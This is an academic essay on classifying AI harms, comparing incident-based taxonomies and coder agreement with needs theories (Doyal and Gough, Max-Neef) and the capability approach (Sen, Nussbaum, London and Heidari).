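Rights and general lists of harms face another objection. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) argue in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* that broad categories cannot be applied until a community has reworked them in its own terms. In education, their example, schools place a high value on letting pupils make mistakes safely, yet pupils accept more surveillance by teachers than adults would elsewhere, and more sharing of sensitive information with parents.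 A standard definition of "privacy loss" would probably count some ordinary schooling as harm and miss some real damage. This is a good reason to write local definitions, but if every sector also chose its own top-level categories, a regulator could no longer compare schools with hospitals. Kennedy and Vargas Campos also call general classifications essential starting points.

### Whether a list needs a theory

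Without a theory of what people need, nobody can tell when a list of harms is complete. CSET has an "Other" category, MIT added three categories to CSET's ten, and Abercrombie and colleagues say that new types will almost certainly be necessary. In each case, the makers discover a gap when an incident doesn't fit. With such a theory, they could look for gaps in advance by checking whether each need has a category. They could do a similar check with a legal charter, which would reveal omissions such as the missing entry for family life.

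A theory could also explain why two categories are separate. A worker replaced by software could appear three times in the taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues, under "livelihood loss" (financial), "job loss" (societal) and "loss of social rights", which includes the right to work (human rights). They accept this overlap because they never meant the specific harms to be mutually exclusive, and they let annotators record as many as they find. But someone adding up harms can't tell from the taxonomy whether this worker has suffered three losses or one loss recorded three times.

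There is good evidence that a list drawn from incidents is easier to apply and revise. Abercrombie and colleagues annotated incidents, compared their answers and rewrote definitions week after week. In *HarmPot* (2024), a project on social media posts that might lead to harm offline, annotators at first barely agreed about how much harm a post could do. After the team merged overlapping labels, combining race, ethnicity and nationality into "descent", and clarified its instructions, agreement roughly doubled. A philosopher working alone wouldn't have found out which labels annotators confuse.

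Incidents can also show where general categories are too coarse. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 reported incidents involving children, starting from the categories of Shelby and others. In a pilot, some cases didn't properly fit the more specific labels for adults. These mainly involved sexualisation, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and emotional dependence on a chatbot, so they added labels for them.

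When categories are revised, however, old annotations stop matching new ones. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) reused 816 annotations made with the AIAAIC taxonomy, and its data contain both "psychological" and "emotional and psychological" as separate categories, probably because the names changed between versions. Reported incidents are also a biased guide to what belongs on a list of harms. In March 2023, more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English, according to CSET. Nearly all reports also depend on somebody finding an event newsworthy, and harms that build up slowly seldom produce such an event.

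The reply is therefore stronger for the lower levels of a taxonomy, where the questions are about wording and detail, than for the top level, where the question is which kinds of loss exist. A team can take its broad categories from a theory and its narrow ones from incidents. Jiao and colleagues did much the same, except that they took their broad categories from earlier taxonomies.

### How well coders agree

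Most researchers who test a harm taxonomy use Krippendorff's alpha. It works on the same scale as Cohen's kappa but can handle more than two coders. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

Abercrombie and colleagues built software that calculated alpha for every incident. Over nine rounds in early 2024, they made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents and expected the average alpha to rise as the taxonomy improved, but the text of the paper gives no values. All the annotators belonged to the group writing the definitions, so a high alpha would have shown agreement within that group, which is easier to reach than agreement among outsiders.

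*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) presents a taxonomy for security incidents involving AI and reports figures from another test, in which three of its authors tried out the taxonomy on a handful of cases.

| Test | What people coded | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 incidents involving children | Category of harm | 0.73 (alpha) |
| | | Failure mode | 0.67 (alpha) |
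| | | Whether to flag a plausible worst case | 0.58 (kappa) |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | 5 AI incidents | All fields of the taxonomy | 0.65 to 0.78, mean 0.71 |
| *HarmPot* | Social media posts, about 500 in the first round | Size of the potential harm | 0.25, then 0.53 after revision |

The test by Jiao and colleagues is the most informative, because the same people coded the same incidents by harm and by cause. They agreed slightly more about harm (0.73) than about cause (0.67), though both figures fall in the tentative range. Some of the disagreement about failure modes was over whether a use was malicious or merely improper, which depends on motives that news reports often don't establish. In the security test, coders disagreed most about harm, but two of the three had much less background than the third, and five incidents are too few to support a firm conclusion. On this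 evidence, harm is probably about as easy to code as cause, and perhaps a little easier.

Coders may also agree because they follow rules that discard information. Jiao and colleagues let coders record only one harm to an individual and one to the wider population for each incident. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The coders recorded a loss of rights and freedoms because there was no bodily injury, so the harm codes omit any fear the student felt. In another, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. The coders recorded the individual harm as loss of life and did not record his earlier distress as a harm. Coders who follow such rules carefully will agree, but their data will understate psychological harm.

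The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page explains that two people independently classify every incident that CSET codes. CSET found that annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. For example, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would say this only disappointed viewers, while others would say it caused the referee or the fans emotional distress. Better definitions and examples help, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that they didn't eliminate disagreement, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience. According to Vei and colleagues, the database's curators also often give the same incident different severity ratings because the reports are incomplete.

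In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied why people disagree about harm. They asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100. They chose mostly borderline requests, which people were likely to disagree about. Features of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Requests involving harm to children, self-harm or crime scored higher, while those involving psychological or social harm scored lower.

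The raters' own characteristics explained only about 2% of the variation, or 7% when Li and colleagues included combinations of characteristics. People who had experienced more abuse online, or who used social media more, gave higher ratings. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. The effect of some characteristics also depended on the content. Political affiliation, for instance, affected how much weight a person gave to harm to children. The raters judged how harmful requests were, and did not rate real incidents or sort harms into categories. Still, if people generally give less weight to psychological harm, a team that chooses its categories by asking what seems harmful may leave it out or put it last. The disagreements also follow patterns, so averaging the ratings would partly hide how they depend on who gave them.

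None of these tests used a list of needs or capabilities, such as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's. CSET's experience suggests that, whichever theory the categories came from, coders would agree about a lost home or a missed meal but disagree about lost friendship or lost control over one's life. To find out whether a needs-based taxonomy is easier or harder to apply, researchers would have to have the same coders classify the same incidents with both kinds of list.

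## Basic needs as a list of what can be harmed

A basic need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whatever else that person wants. People who have lost their appetite still need food, for example. The idea suits a taxonomy of harms because each need corresponds to a kind of loss. If people need shelter, losing it harms them, whether the cause is a flood, a landlord or a computer program.

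Needs differ from wants because people can want things they don't need and need things they have never heard of. *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare* (Gough, 2014) gives the example of a diabetic, who needs insulin even without knowing it exists. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, and economists often measure its strength by what people would pay. On that measure, a collector's wish for one more painting can outweigh a homeless person's wish for a warm room. A satisfier is a good, service, activity or relationship through which people meet a need in a given society. For example, rice and bread both satisfy the need for food.

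A taxonomy based on wants would depend on what victims complain about. Applicants rejected because of a hidden score may not know they have lost anything, and people who have been poor for years may have stopped hoping for more. A taxonomy based on satisfiers would need new categories whenever products or customs changed.

In an influential account of how needs relate to harm, the philosopher David Wiggins distinguished two senses of "need" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*). In the instrumental sense, people need something for a purpose, whatever that purpose is. An arsonist needs a match in this sense, but that gives nobody a reason to provide one. In the categorical sense, the purpose of avoiding harm is part of the word's meaning, so people need whatever they must have to avoid it.

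Wiggins also asked how bad the harm would be, how urgently someone must act to prevent it, how entrenched the need is, and whether there is a substitute for what is missing. He counted a need as vital if the harm would be bad, the need is entrenched and there is hardly any substitute. These questions could help grade AI incidents. An office worker who loses access to one chatbot can usually find another, but a patient may have no alternative to a drug that an insurer's software has refused to cover.

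### Whether the definition is circular

The political theorist Brian Barry argued that every need is a need for some further end. If Mary needs a hat to avoid sunburn, the sunburn is what matters, and the word "need" adds nothing. Wiggins replied that when a need is categorical, avoiding harm is already part of what "need" means, so it isn't a further end.

That answer creates a problem for a taxonomy. If a need is whatever people must have to avoid harm, and a harm is whatever leaves a need unmet, the definitions are circular. Nobody could use them to decide whether, say, losing touch with friends belongs on the list.

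Describing serious harm without mentioning needs avoids the circularity. Len Doyal and Ian Gough's 1991 book *A Theory of Human Need* counts a harm as serious if it badly impairs people's ability to pursue whatever kind of life they think good. In practice, a seriously harmed person can no longer take a proper part in the life of their society. The philosopher David Miller similarly holds that people suffer harm when they can't live a minimally decent life in the society they belong to. Researchers can then investigate whether losing friends impairs people in this way, and could find that it doesn't. People can still disagree about what counts as taking part or as a decent life.

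A list of basic needs covers only serious harm. A millionaire who loses €30,000 to a scammer using a cloned voice has been harmed but still has food, a home and a social life. A needs-based taxonomy would have to add a category for lesser losses or deliberately leave them out.

### Basic needs in development policy

Needs became a tool of policy in the 1970s, after many development economists concluded that economic growth was doing too little for the poor. In 1976 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, proposed that countries make meeting basic needs a central aim of their development plans. Its programme covered what a family has to consume, such as food, shelter and clothing, and essential services such as safe water, sanitation, public transport, health care and education. The ILO also called for people to take part in the decisions that affect them.

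Reader's *A Philosophy of Need* traces the basic needs approach from Dharam Ghai and others at the ILO to Paul Streeten, Frances Stewart and their colleagues, who developed it for the World Bank. Their reasoning resembles the case for sorting AI risks by harm. A country's average income doesn't show whether its children have clean water, so a government that wants children to have clean water should measure their access to it directly.

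The basic needs approach dominated work on global poverty until the early 1980s. But its supporters wrote much more about how to meet needs than about why some things counted as basic needs and others did not. Doyal and Gough tried to explain the distinction.

### Doyal and Gough's theory

Doyal and Gough derive their list in three steps, which Gough, in *Lists and thresholds*, summarises:

1. They start from the idea that everybody has a basic interest in taking part in some form of social life, because people can pursue their goals only by interacting with others.
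2. They ask what a person must have to do this in any culture. Their answer is physical health and autonomy, which are the two basic needs.
3. They ask what everyone requires in order to be healthy and autonomous. Scientific evidence and comparisons between cultures give them eleven "intermediate needs".

| Basic need | Intermediate needs that mainly contribute to it |
|---|---|
| Physical health | Clean water and nutritious food; protective housing; safe working conditions; safe physical surroundings; safe childbirth and birth control; suitable health care |
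| Autonomy | A secure childhood; significant primary relationships; physical security; economic security; appropriate education |

Autonomy here means being able to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. It depends on a person's mental health, how well they understand their culture and what it expects of them, and their opportunities to do things that matter socially. A higher level, "critical autonomy", requires political freedom and means being able to question the rules of one's own culture and work with others to change them.

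The MIT repository puts all of this into one subdomain, "loss of human agency and autonomy". Doyal and Gough's account is more helpful because it separates losses that have different remedies. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions damages their mental health, fake news can damage people's understanding of their society, and a hiring algorithm that keeps rejecting someone takes away opportunities.

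The theory also provides a test for adding categories, which the lists drawn from incidents lacked. Something is an intermediate need only if everyone requires it for health or autonomy. Doyal and Gough leave out sexual relationships, for instance, because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them. The philosopher Kate Soper called the resulting list "somewhat puritanical and limited". That is fair, but a short list is useful when the aim is to identify serious harm.

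Doyal and Gough set a threshold for each intermediate need at the point where more of it brings no further benefit. Better nutrition, for example, improves health by smaller and smaller amounts, and too much vitamin A or D is harmful. For health and autonomy, they use the best standards that any society has achieved, which in the late 1980s meant Sweden's. An assessor can measure an AI harm against these thresholds and standards. Gough admits that the threshold for health care is hard to locate, because huge spending can still bring marginal improvements, and that the same is true to a lesser extent for education and economic security. Assessing how automation affects wages would therefore still require judgement.

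In the Dutch benefits scandal, families lost economic security when officials stopped their payments and demanded money back. Some were evicted and lost protective housing. Divorces and the removal of children damaged primary relationships, and the children lost security in childhood and often their education too. The list therefore covers the loss of a child, which was missing from the 69 specific harms of Abercrombie and colleagues. But it has no category for unfair treatment as such. If officials had wrongly flagged a family because of its citizenship and corrected the mistake within a day, the family's needs would all still have been met, but it would have had good reason to complain.

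Doyal and Gough treat damage to society separately from harm to individual needs. They identify four "societal preconditions", things every society must do to survive: produce goods, raise children, pass on its culture and maintain political authority. A scandal that destroys trust in government weakens political authority, and people may later be less able to meet their needs. Keeping the two categories apart helps to avoid counting the same damage twice.

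Since needs lack the legal authority of rights, Doyal and Gough give a moral argument for meeting them. Every social group expects its members to perform duties, and it would be inconsistent to deny them what they need to do so. Members are therefore entitled to have their basic needs met. In a large society, this means supporting institutions that meet the needs of strangers. The argument is fairly persuasive about what a state owes to working adults. It is weaker for babies and for people too ill to have duties, and it doesn't show which needs a particular software company must protect.

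### Whether needs vary by culture

One objection is that people in different societies need different things. A herder might need camels, and an office worker in New York might need the internet. Needs also seem to change over time, since refrigerators and central heating were once luxuries.

Doyal and Gough treat things like internet access as satisfiers, which are means of meeting a need. A herder and an office worker both need economic security, but they get it in different ways. Miller makes a slightly different distinction, between the basic needs that people have in any society and "societal needs", such as literacy, which they have only in some. On either account, losing internet access can seriously harm a person in New York even though the internet is not a universal need.

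Some critics go further and argue that even health means different things in different cultures. Doyal and Gough respond first with the example of tuberculosis. People may explain it as an infection or as something else, but it disables them in similar ways, and they normally try to overcome it. Depression is a harder case, but Doyal and Gough cite evidence that sufferers in very different cultures experience hopelessness, indecision, a sense of futility and lack of energy.

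They also accuse relativists of inconsistency for rejecting universal standards while relying on one to defend a favoured view. The evidence about illness is more convincing than this accusation, which may be true of particular relativists but doesn't show that any list is correct.

In her review of *A Theory of Human Need*, Soper (1993) mainly objects that more abstract claims about universal needs are less controversial but also less useful for deciding what to provide. Few relativists deny that people need to avoid serious physical or mental harm, but they object when somebody claims to know exactly what that requires.

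The intermediate needs are meant to bridge this gap. Cuisines and houses vary, but all adequate diets provide enough calories, and all adequate houses keep out the weather and disease-carrying pests. Doyal and Gough call such properties "universal satisfier characteristics". They would combine expert knowledge with the experience of the people concerned to find out which satisfiers work in a particular place.

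Soper's objection is a bigger problem for welfare policy than for a taxonomy of harms, because a ministry has to decide what kind of houses to build, while an analyst classifying an incident only has to recognise that a family no longer has adequate housing. The distinction between needs and satisfiers also partly answers Kennedy and Vargas Campos's complaint that general categories don't fit particular communities. Schools and hospitals could share a category for loss of security in childhood and each write their own description of how it happens.

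### Max-Neef's needs and satisfiers

The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef and his colleagues Elizalde and Hopenhayn published a longer list in Spanish in 1986 and in English in 1989. Their list, in *Development and Human Needs*, has nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness (rest and time to reflect), creation, identity and freedom. They argue that these needs are the same in all cultures and periods, and that cultures differ in how they satisfy them. They also consider four aspects of each need: being, having, doing and interacting. This gives a table with 36 cells, which a community can fill in with its own ways of satisfying the needs.

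Max-Neef and his colleagues' longer list covers some additional losses. Suppose an illustrator's clients switch to image generators and she finds an office job at the same pay. Her economic security is intact, so Doyal and Gough would count a serious harm only if the change damaged her health or autonomy. Max-Neef and his colleagues could also record a loss under the need for creation, and perhaps identity, but it is harder to say when such losses are serious.

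A displaced worker's loss could appear three times in the taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues. Classifying harms by need helps with this problem. In Max-Neef's terms, a job is a satisfier, a means of meeting needs, so losing it isn't a separate kind of harm. The analyst instead asks which needs the job was meeting. Max-Neef and colleagues describe how people who are unemployed for a long time may go through shock, optimism, pessimism and finally fatalism. They may struggle to subsist and feel unprotected, while family conflict damages affection, isolation reduces participation and low self-esteem weakens identity. A worker who quickly finds another job may suffer none of these five losses.

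Max-Neef also classifies satisfiers by what they do to needs. P2P Foundation's *The Max-Neef Model of Human-Scale Development* lists five types:

| Type of satisfier | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synergic | Meets one need and helps to meet others | Breastfeeding, which gives a baby food, protection and affection |
| Singular | Meets one need and has little effect on others | Insurance, for protection |
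| Inhibiting | Meets one need to excess and makes others harder to meet | An overprotective family, for protection |
| Pseudo-satisfier | Gives a false sense of meeting a need and may eventually make it harder to meet | Status symbols, for identity |
| Violator or destroyer | People adopt it to meet a need, but it prevents them from doing so and damages other needs | An arms race, for protection |

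This classification could help analysts notice harm from AI products that work as intended and that their users like. Incident databases tend to miss such harm because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

### An AI companion as a possible pseudo-satisfier

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend or romantic partner. Suppose a lonely man talks to one every evening. His need is called affection on Max-Neef's list and significant primary relationships on Doyal and Gough's. In Max-Neef's terms, the companion is synergic if the conversations give him the confidence to phone his sister, but a pseudo-satisfier if he stops phoning her because they make him feel loved.

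There is good evidence that AI companions can make people feel less lonely for a while. In experiments that Julian De Freitas and colleagues published in 2025, talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. People who used one for a week also felt less lonely after their conversations. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect.

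Longer studies are less encouraging. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to socialise less. But the participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. In randomised trials with 3,532 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. Over a month, people found relationship-seeking AI less appealing but showed more signs of attachment to it. Extensive use had no discernible benefit for their psychological and social health.

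There are also reports of individual harm, including the cases of children's emotional dependence that Jiao and colleagues classified. These reports show that dependence happens, but not how common it is or how many other users benefit.

Kirk and colleagues found roughly what one would expect of a pseudo-satisfier, since people became more attached to something that wasn't making them better off. But these results don't show that companions weaken people's ability to form relationships. Measuring loneliness just after a conversation can't show this either, because a pseudo-satisfier would also make people feel better at first. A better study would randomly give some people a companion and track everyone's friendships for a year or more. The effect probably differs between users, since a housebound widow with no visitors has fewer relationships to lose than a teenager who stops seeing classmates.

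Taking a companion away can also do harm. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people are harmed if they can't get what they need to satisfy a desire they can't control, such as an addiction. A user who can't stop wanting a companion might therefore be harmed if its maker shut it down, even if the companion had damaged the user's friendships. A regulator who concluded that a companion was a pseudo-satisfier would still have to plan for the people who depended on it.

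### The UN's seven kinds of security

The United Nations has a shorter list that governments already know. Its 1994 *Human Development Report* introduced "human security", meaning the security of people rather than states, and grouped the main threats under economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political security. Mahbub ul Haq, who led this work, had earlier worked on basic needs with Streeten. Gasper (2020), in *Human Security*, describes the seven categories as a checklist of the values under threat, not a list of threats. They are therefore closer to categories of harm than of cause.

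Human security also includes stability. A family may have enough to eat today but be one missed payment away from hunger. A record of past harms would leave this family out, but an analyst of human security would ask what could go wrong and how the family would cope. This makes the approach suitable for risks as well as incidents.

The British military has applied the list to AI. *What does it mean to assess and consider Human Centricity* is one of a set of cards for teams developing AI at the Ministry of Defence, and was made with Dstl, the ministry's science and technology laboratory. Developers who follow it identify everyone a system could affect, including civilians and adversaries. They then consider the system's effects on seven factors, which closely match the UN's, and must show that the benefits outweigh the harms.

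The card lists some harms that a test of the weapon alone would miss. Under personal security, for example, it includes psychological harm and damage to reputation. It also mentions that operating a system might affect military personnel in ways that later make domestic violence more likely.

Other parts are less useful. The entry on food discusses prices, imports and food banks in the UK but gives no example of how an AI system could affect any of them. The entry on economic security begins with the economic well-being of the state, although human security is meant to start with individuals. The card also has no thresholds. This is understandable, because it is meant to encourage discussion and not to replace a formal risk assessment, but two teams could easily reach different conclusions about the same system.

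The seven categories also omit education and close relationships. An analyst could classify the damage from an AI companion under health or community security, but neither category describes the loss of a friendship well. Some work uses only part of the list. Corrigan's *AI For Human Security* (2024), for example, concentrates on "freedom from fear", meaning protection from violence and abuses of fundamental rights, and mostly discusses how AI could help, such as by predicting where refugees will go and mapping floods.

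### Needs-aware AI

In *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, Watkins and Human (2022) argue that developers should consider human needs when they design AI systems. They observe that people often call serving human needs a goal of AI without defining what a need is. Developers may then build whatever customers will pay for. Watkins and Human also warn that whoever defines needs has power over others. A medical system that decides what a patient needs has much more power than one that only lists possible treatments.

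In a longer paper, Human and Watkins (2022) describe three ways to connect needs with AI. Developers can use knowledge of needs in their systems, people can learn about needs by building such systems, and AI can help study how people meet their needs. One method is "needs-mining", in which software analyses social media and other data for signs of what users need, desire or prefer. Needs-mining will probably find wants more easily than needs, since people post about what they want and may not know what they need.

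Human and Watkins define a need as something necessary for the well-being or functioning of a system, which can be a person, an organisation or a society. The definition is useful for thinking about conflicts between these systems, but it is too broad for a taxonomy of harm to people. The Dutch tax authorities arguably needed to recover money to pay for their fraud operation, and treating that need as comparable to a family's need for housing would hide what was wrong with the operation. Watkins and Human also deliberately leave typologies of needs for later discussion and offer no list of categories.

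No published taxonomy of AI harms appears to take all its categories from a theory of basic needs. The military card comes closest, but its categories come from defence policy, and it doesn't explain why there are seven. Doyal and Gough's list would be a better starting point because it comes with a test for adding or removing categories. Someone would still have to write definitions for AI incidents and test them.

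### Counting goods or looking at lives

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the basic needs approach concentrated too much on goods. For example, someone with an intestinal disease may remain malnourished after eating the same amount as a healthy neighbour. Sen thought policy should consider what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities.

Streeten and Stewart never regarded goods as the ultimate aim. Both included non-material needs such as employment, and Streeten wrote that the purpose of development was to give everyone the opportunity for a full life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore considers Sen's criticism unfair to the theory. It may be a fairer criticism of how governments applied the theory, because officials have a reason to count food and clinics, which are easier to count than full lives.

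People who classify AI harms could make the same mistake. Suppose a benefits agency replaces its offices with a chatbot and keeps every payment at the same level. A parent who reads poorly or has no reliable phone may no longer be able to claim the benefit. An analyst who checked only whether the benefit still existed would find no harm. Using Doyal and Gough's list, the analyst could identify a loss of economic security, but only by looking at what had happened to the parent.

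## Capabilities: harm as the loss of real options

According to the capability approach, a parent who can't use a benefits agency's chatbot has lost a real option, even if the agency still offers the same payment. Amartya Sen began to develop the approach in the 1970s, and Martha Nussbaum later added a list of things that everyone must be able to do and be.

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well fed or taking part in politics. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning. In Sen's example, a man who fasts for religious reasons and a man who has no food may eat equally little and become equally weak, so their functionings are the same. But the fasting man could eat if he chose to, so only the starving man lacks the capability to be well fed.

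Suppose two men each talk to an AI companion every evening. One could easily see friends but prefers the chatbot, while the other has become too anxious to phone anyone. Both might count as lacking close relationships on Doyal and Gough's list, but on Sen's account only the anxious man lacks the capability to have them.

A formal right does not by itself give someone a capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. It also matters which options a person can have together. A poor single parent might be able to take a job with long hours or look after her children properly, but not both, and an analyst who checked each option separately would miss this problem.

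A conversion factor is a personal, social or environmental condition that determines how far a person can turn a resource into a functioning. A bicycle gives people mobility only if they can ride it (personal), their society lets them (social) and there are usable roads (environmental). An AI system can be the resource. A medical chatbot, for example, is useless to someone who can't read. An AI system can also change how useful other resources are, as when software that allocates doctors' appointments affects how much people benefit from health insurance.

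### Nussbaum's ten central capabilities

Nussbaum argues that every government should guarantee its citizens a threshold level of ten capabilities, because a life that lacks even one of them falls short of human dignity. The examples of losses below are not Nussbaum's.

| Capability | Roughly what it covers | How an AI system could damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Living a life of normal length | A driverless car kills a pedestrian |
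| Bodily health | Good health, enough food, adequate shelter | A family loses its home after software stops its benefits |
| Bodily integrity | Moving freely, safety from assault, control over one's own body | Police arrest a woman whom face recognition has misidentified |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Using one's mind, with the education this requires | A faulty marking algorithm keeps a pupil out of university |
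| Emotions | Forming attachments without overwhelming fear or anxiety | Classmates terrify a girl with fake nude pictures of her |
| Practical reason | Forming one's own idea of a good life and planning for it | A chatbot encourages a user's delusions |
| Affiliation | Living with others, and being their equal without humiliation | A tax authority treats applicants as suspects because of their citizenship |
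| Other species | Living in relation to animals, plants and nature | A data centre destroys a community's wetland |
| Play | Laughter and recreation | Scheduling software leaves a worker no predictable free time |
| Control over one's environment | Taking part in politics, holding property, seeking work on equal terms | A hiring tool rejects everyone with a gap in their CV |

Affiliation covers the unfair treatment that Doyal and Gough's list left out, such as flagging a Dutch family because of its citizenship, even if officials correct the mistake within a day. It is hard to say whether one day of this puts a family below the threshold, because Nussbaum leaves each country to set the exact thresholds.

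### From lost options to harm

On the capability account of harm, how well off people are depends on what they can do and be. That depends on both their resources and their conversion factors, so damage to either can make them worse off. An AI system therefore harms someone when it removes a real option or worsens a conversion factor, even if it takes away none of their resources.

Suppose a bank closes its branches and requires customers to log in with a face scan, which doesn't work for a man with severe facial scars. His balance is unchanged, but he can't pay his rent. If one branch stays open 40 kilometres away, he can still pay, but he has to travel for a day to do it. An analyst who recorded only financial losses would find no harm in either case.

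The account needs limits, because not every option is valuable. Losing the choice between two equally good brands of washing liquid is trivial, and losing the opportunity to commit murder harms nobody. One person's new option can also be another person's loss. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, imagines that Ravi wants Sona's car, which cost her $500 and is worth $900 to him. If he buys it for $600, he gains $300 and she gains $100. If he acquires a gun and forces her to give him the car, he gains $900 and she loses $500. The total gain is $400 either way, so an assessment of harm has to consider each person separately to distinguish the robbery from the sale. Voice-cloning software, for instance, gives a fraudster new options at the expense of the people he calls.

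### London and Heidari's model

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn these ideas into a mathematical model of one person affected by an AI system, who need not be its user. It has seven parts:

1. The person can choose among bundles of resources, *x*, which include money, housing, information and any AI system the person can obtain.
2. The person has characteristics, *c*, such as strong legs or the ability to read English.
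3. The person's society has features, *s*, such as libraries, roads and norms about who may travel alone. London and Heidari added this term to Sen's notation.
4. The person chooses a way of using the resources, *f*. The result is a set of functionings, *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*), which amounts to one possible way of living.
5. All the ways of living that the person could reach by choosing a different *x* or *f* make up the person's freedom, *Q*. At the moment of choice, *c* and *s* are fixed.
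6. A function, *r*, scores each way of living on Nussbaum's ten capabilities, which gives a vector of ten numbers. Another vector, *θ*, contains the ten thresholds. The person's "real freedom" consists of the ways of living that reach every threshold, so that *r*(*b*) ≥ *θ* on all ten.
7. The person's considered values, *v*, score each way of living on the person's own goals. The best available lives, *M*, are those that no alternative beats. One life beats another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one.

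The model fits Sen's example well. The fasting man could live above every threshold but chooses a different way of living, while the starving man has no way to live above them all.

London and Heidari then give two conditions that any morally permissible interaction must meet. Under Condition 1, someone who had real freedom beforehand must still have at least one way of living that reaches every threshold. Under Condition 2, for each of the person's best lives, a life that is at least as good for every one of their goals must still be available.

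A made-up example shows how the conditions differ. Ruth is recovering from a stroke. She wants to stay in her own home and sing in a choir, and a subsidised taxi takes her to rehearsals. For brevity, the example includes only two of the ten capabilities, each with a threshold of 5.

| Way of living | Bodily health | Affiliation | Her goal: own home | Her goal: singing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home and go to choir | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
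| Move in with her son | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay at home and not go out | 6 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

The taxi company then replaces its telephone staff with a voice assistant that can't understand Ruth's speech. She can no longer get to choir, although she has as much money as before and the taxis still run. Moving in with her son would keep her above both thresholds, so the change meets Condition 1. But it violates Condition 2, because neither remaining option serves both her goals as well as her old life did. If she had no son to live with, the change would violate Condition 1 too. The same software fault can therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on a person's other options.

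Condition 2 is too strict to serve as a definition of harm. If a hiring tool correctly picks the best applicant, the runner-up may lose the life she most wanted without being wronged. Similarly, a fraud detector can ruin a con artist's plans. London and Heidari say that people may pursue a life plan only if it respects others' basic entitlements, but the formula for Condition 2 doesn't include this limit. They leave the question of whose interests have priority to later work, and they don't explain how to measure the scores. They intend the model as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and explicitly not for a computer to check automatically.

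### People who never wanted the option, and people who expect little

Suppose the police start using face recognition to identify and arrest peaceful protesters. A woman who has never wanted to protest has lost a safe way of doing so. If harm meant frustrating people's wishes, she wouldn't have been harmed. All her best lives are still available, so Condition 2 is met too. But taking part in politics is part of having control over one's environment, and if she no longer has an effective way to oppose the government, she may be below that threshold. If so, her loss is a serious wrong under Condition 1, regardless of what she wants.

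A man who never wanted to be a stock photographer loses an option if image generators destroy the trade, but none of his plans depend on it, and neither does any threshold. It seems right to say that he isn't harmed, because otherwise almost every new technology would harm almost everyone. The weakness of this answer is that London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed, so the model doesn't protect options that someone may come to want in ten years.

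The opposite problem arises when people living in deprivation lower their expectations in order to cope, as Sen documented. Suppose software sets a warehouse worker's hours only a day in advance. After some years she no longer tries to see friends or take evening classes, and she says in a survey that she is satisfied. Because she has given up those plans, a test based on her own goals might not detect any harm. A test based on thresholds could still show that she has no real opportunity to rest, study or plan her life.

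This is a strong argument for thresholds, but it means telling the worker that she is worse off than she thinks. Sen tries to avoid relying entirely on either her opinion or an expert's by defining capabilities as freedoms to do what people "have reason to value". Philosophers disagree about whether this means what the worker values after thinking about it, what she would value after proper reflection or public debate, or what is valuable whether or not she agrees. If she has thought about her life and is content with it, an assessor can say that she has lost something only on the second or third reading.

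Condition 1 also leaves out the people who have least, because it applies only to those who start above every threshold. For people already below one, London and Heidari add in a footnote that an interaction must at least not reduce their access to basic capabilities. Any classification of AI harms would need to make that footnote a main rule, since people who depend on benefits, shelters or public hospitals are often below a threshold before any software makes a decision about them.

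### Five ways of wronging someone

London and Heidari use the model to distinguish five moral failures. Several of their examples involve an older woman and a relative who wants to monitor her at home.

| Failure | What the other person or organisation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Limits her options for her own good, without adequate justification | The relative installs a monitor for her safety, but she cares more about privacy |
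| Coercion | Uses force, or threatens to make her worse off if she refuses | The relative threatens to stop helping her unless she accepts the monitor |
| Deception | Controls her information so that she chooses what they want | The relative hides how much the monitor records |
| Exploitation | Steers her choices for somebody else's material gain | A website's design pushes her into a purchase she doesn't want |
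| Domination | Has enough power to get the choice they want, whatever she values | Someone who controls a social media platform decides which political news she sees |

Domination is the general category. Unjustified paternalism and exploitation are forms of it, and coercion and deception are common ways of carrying them out.

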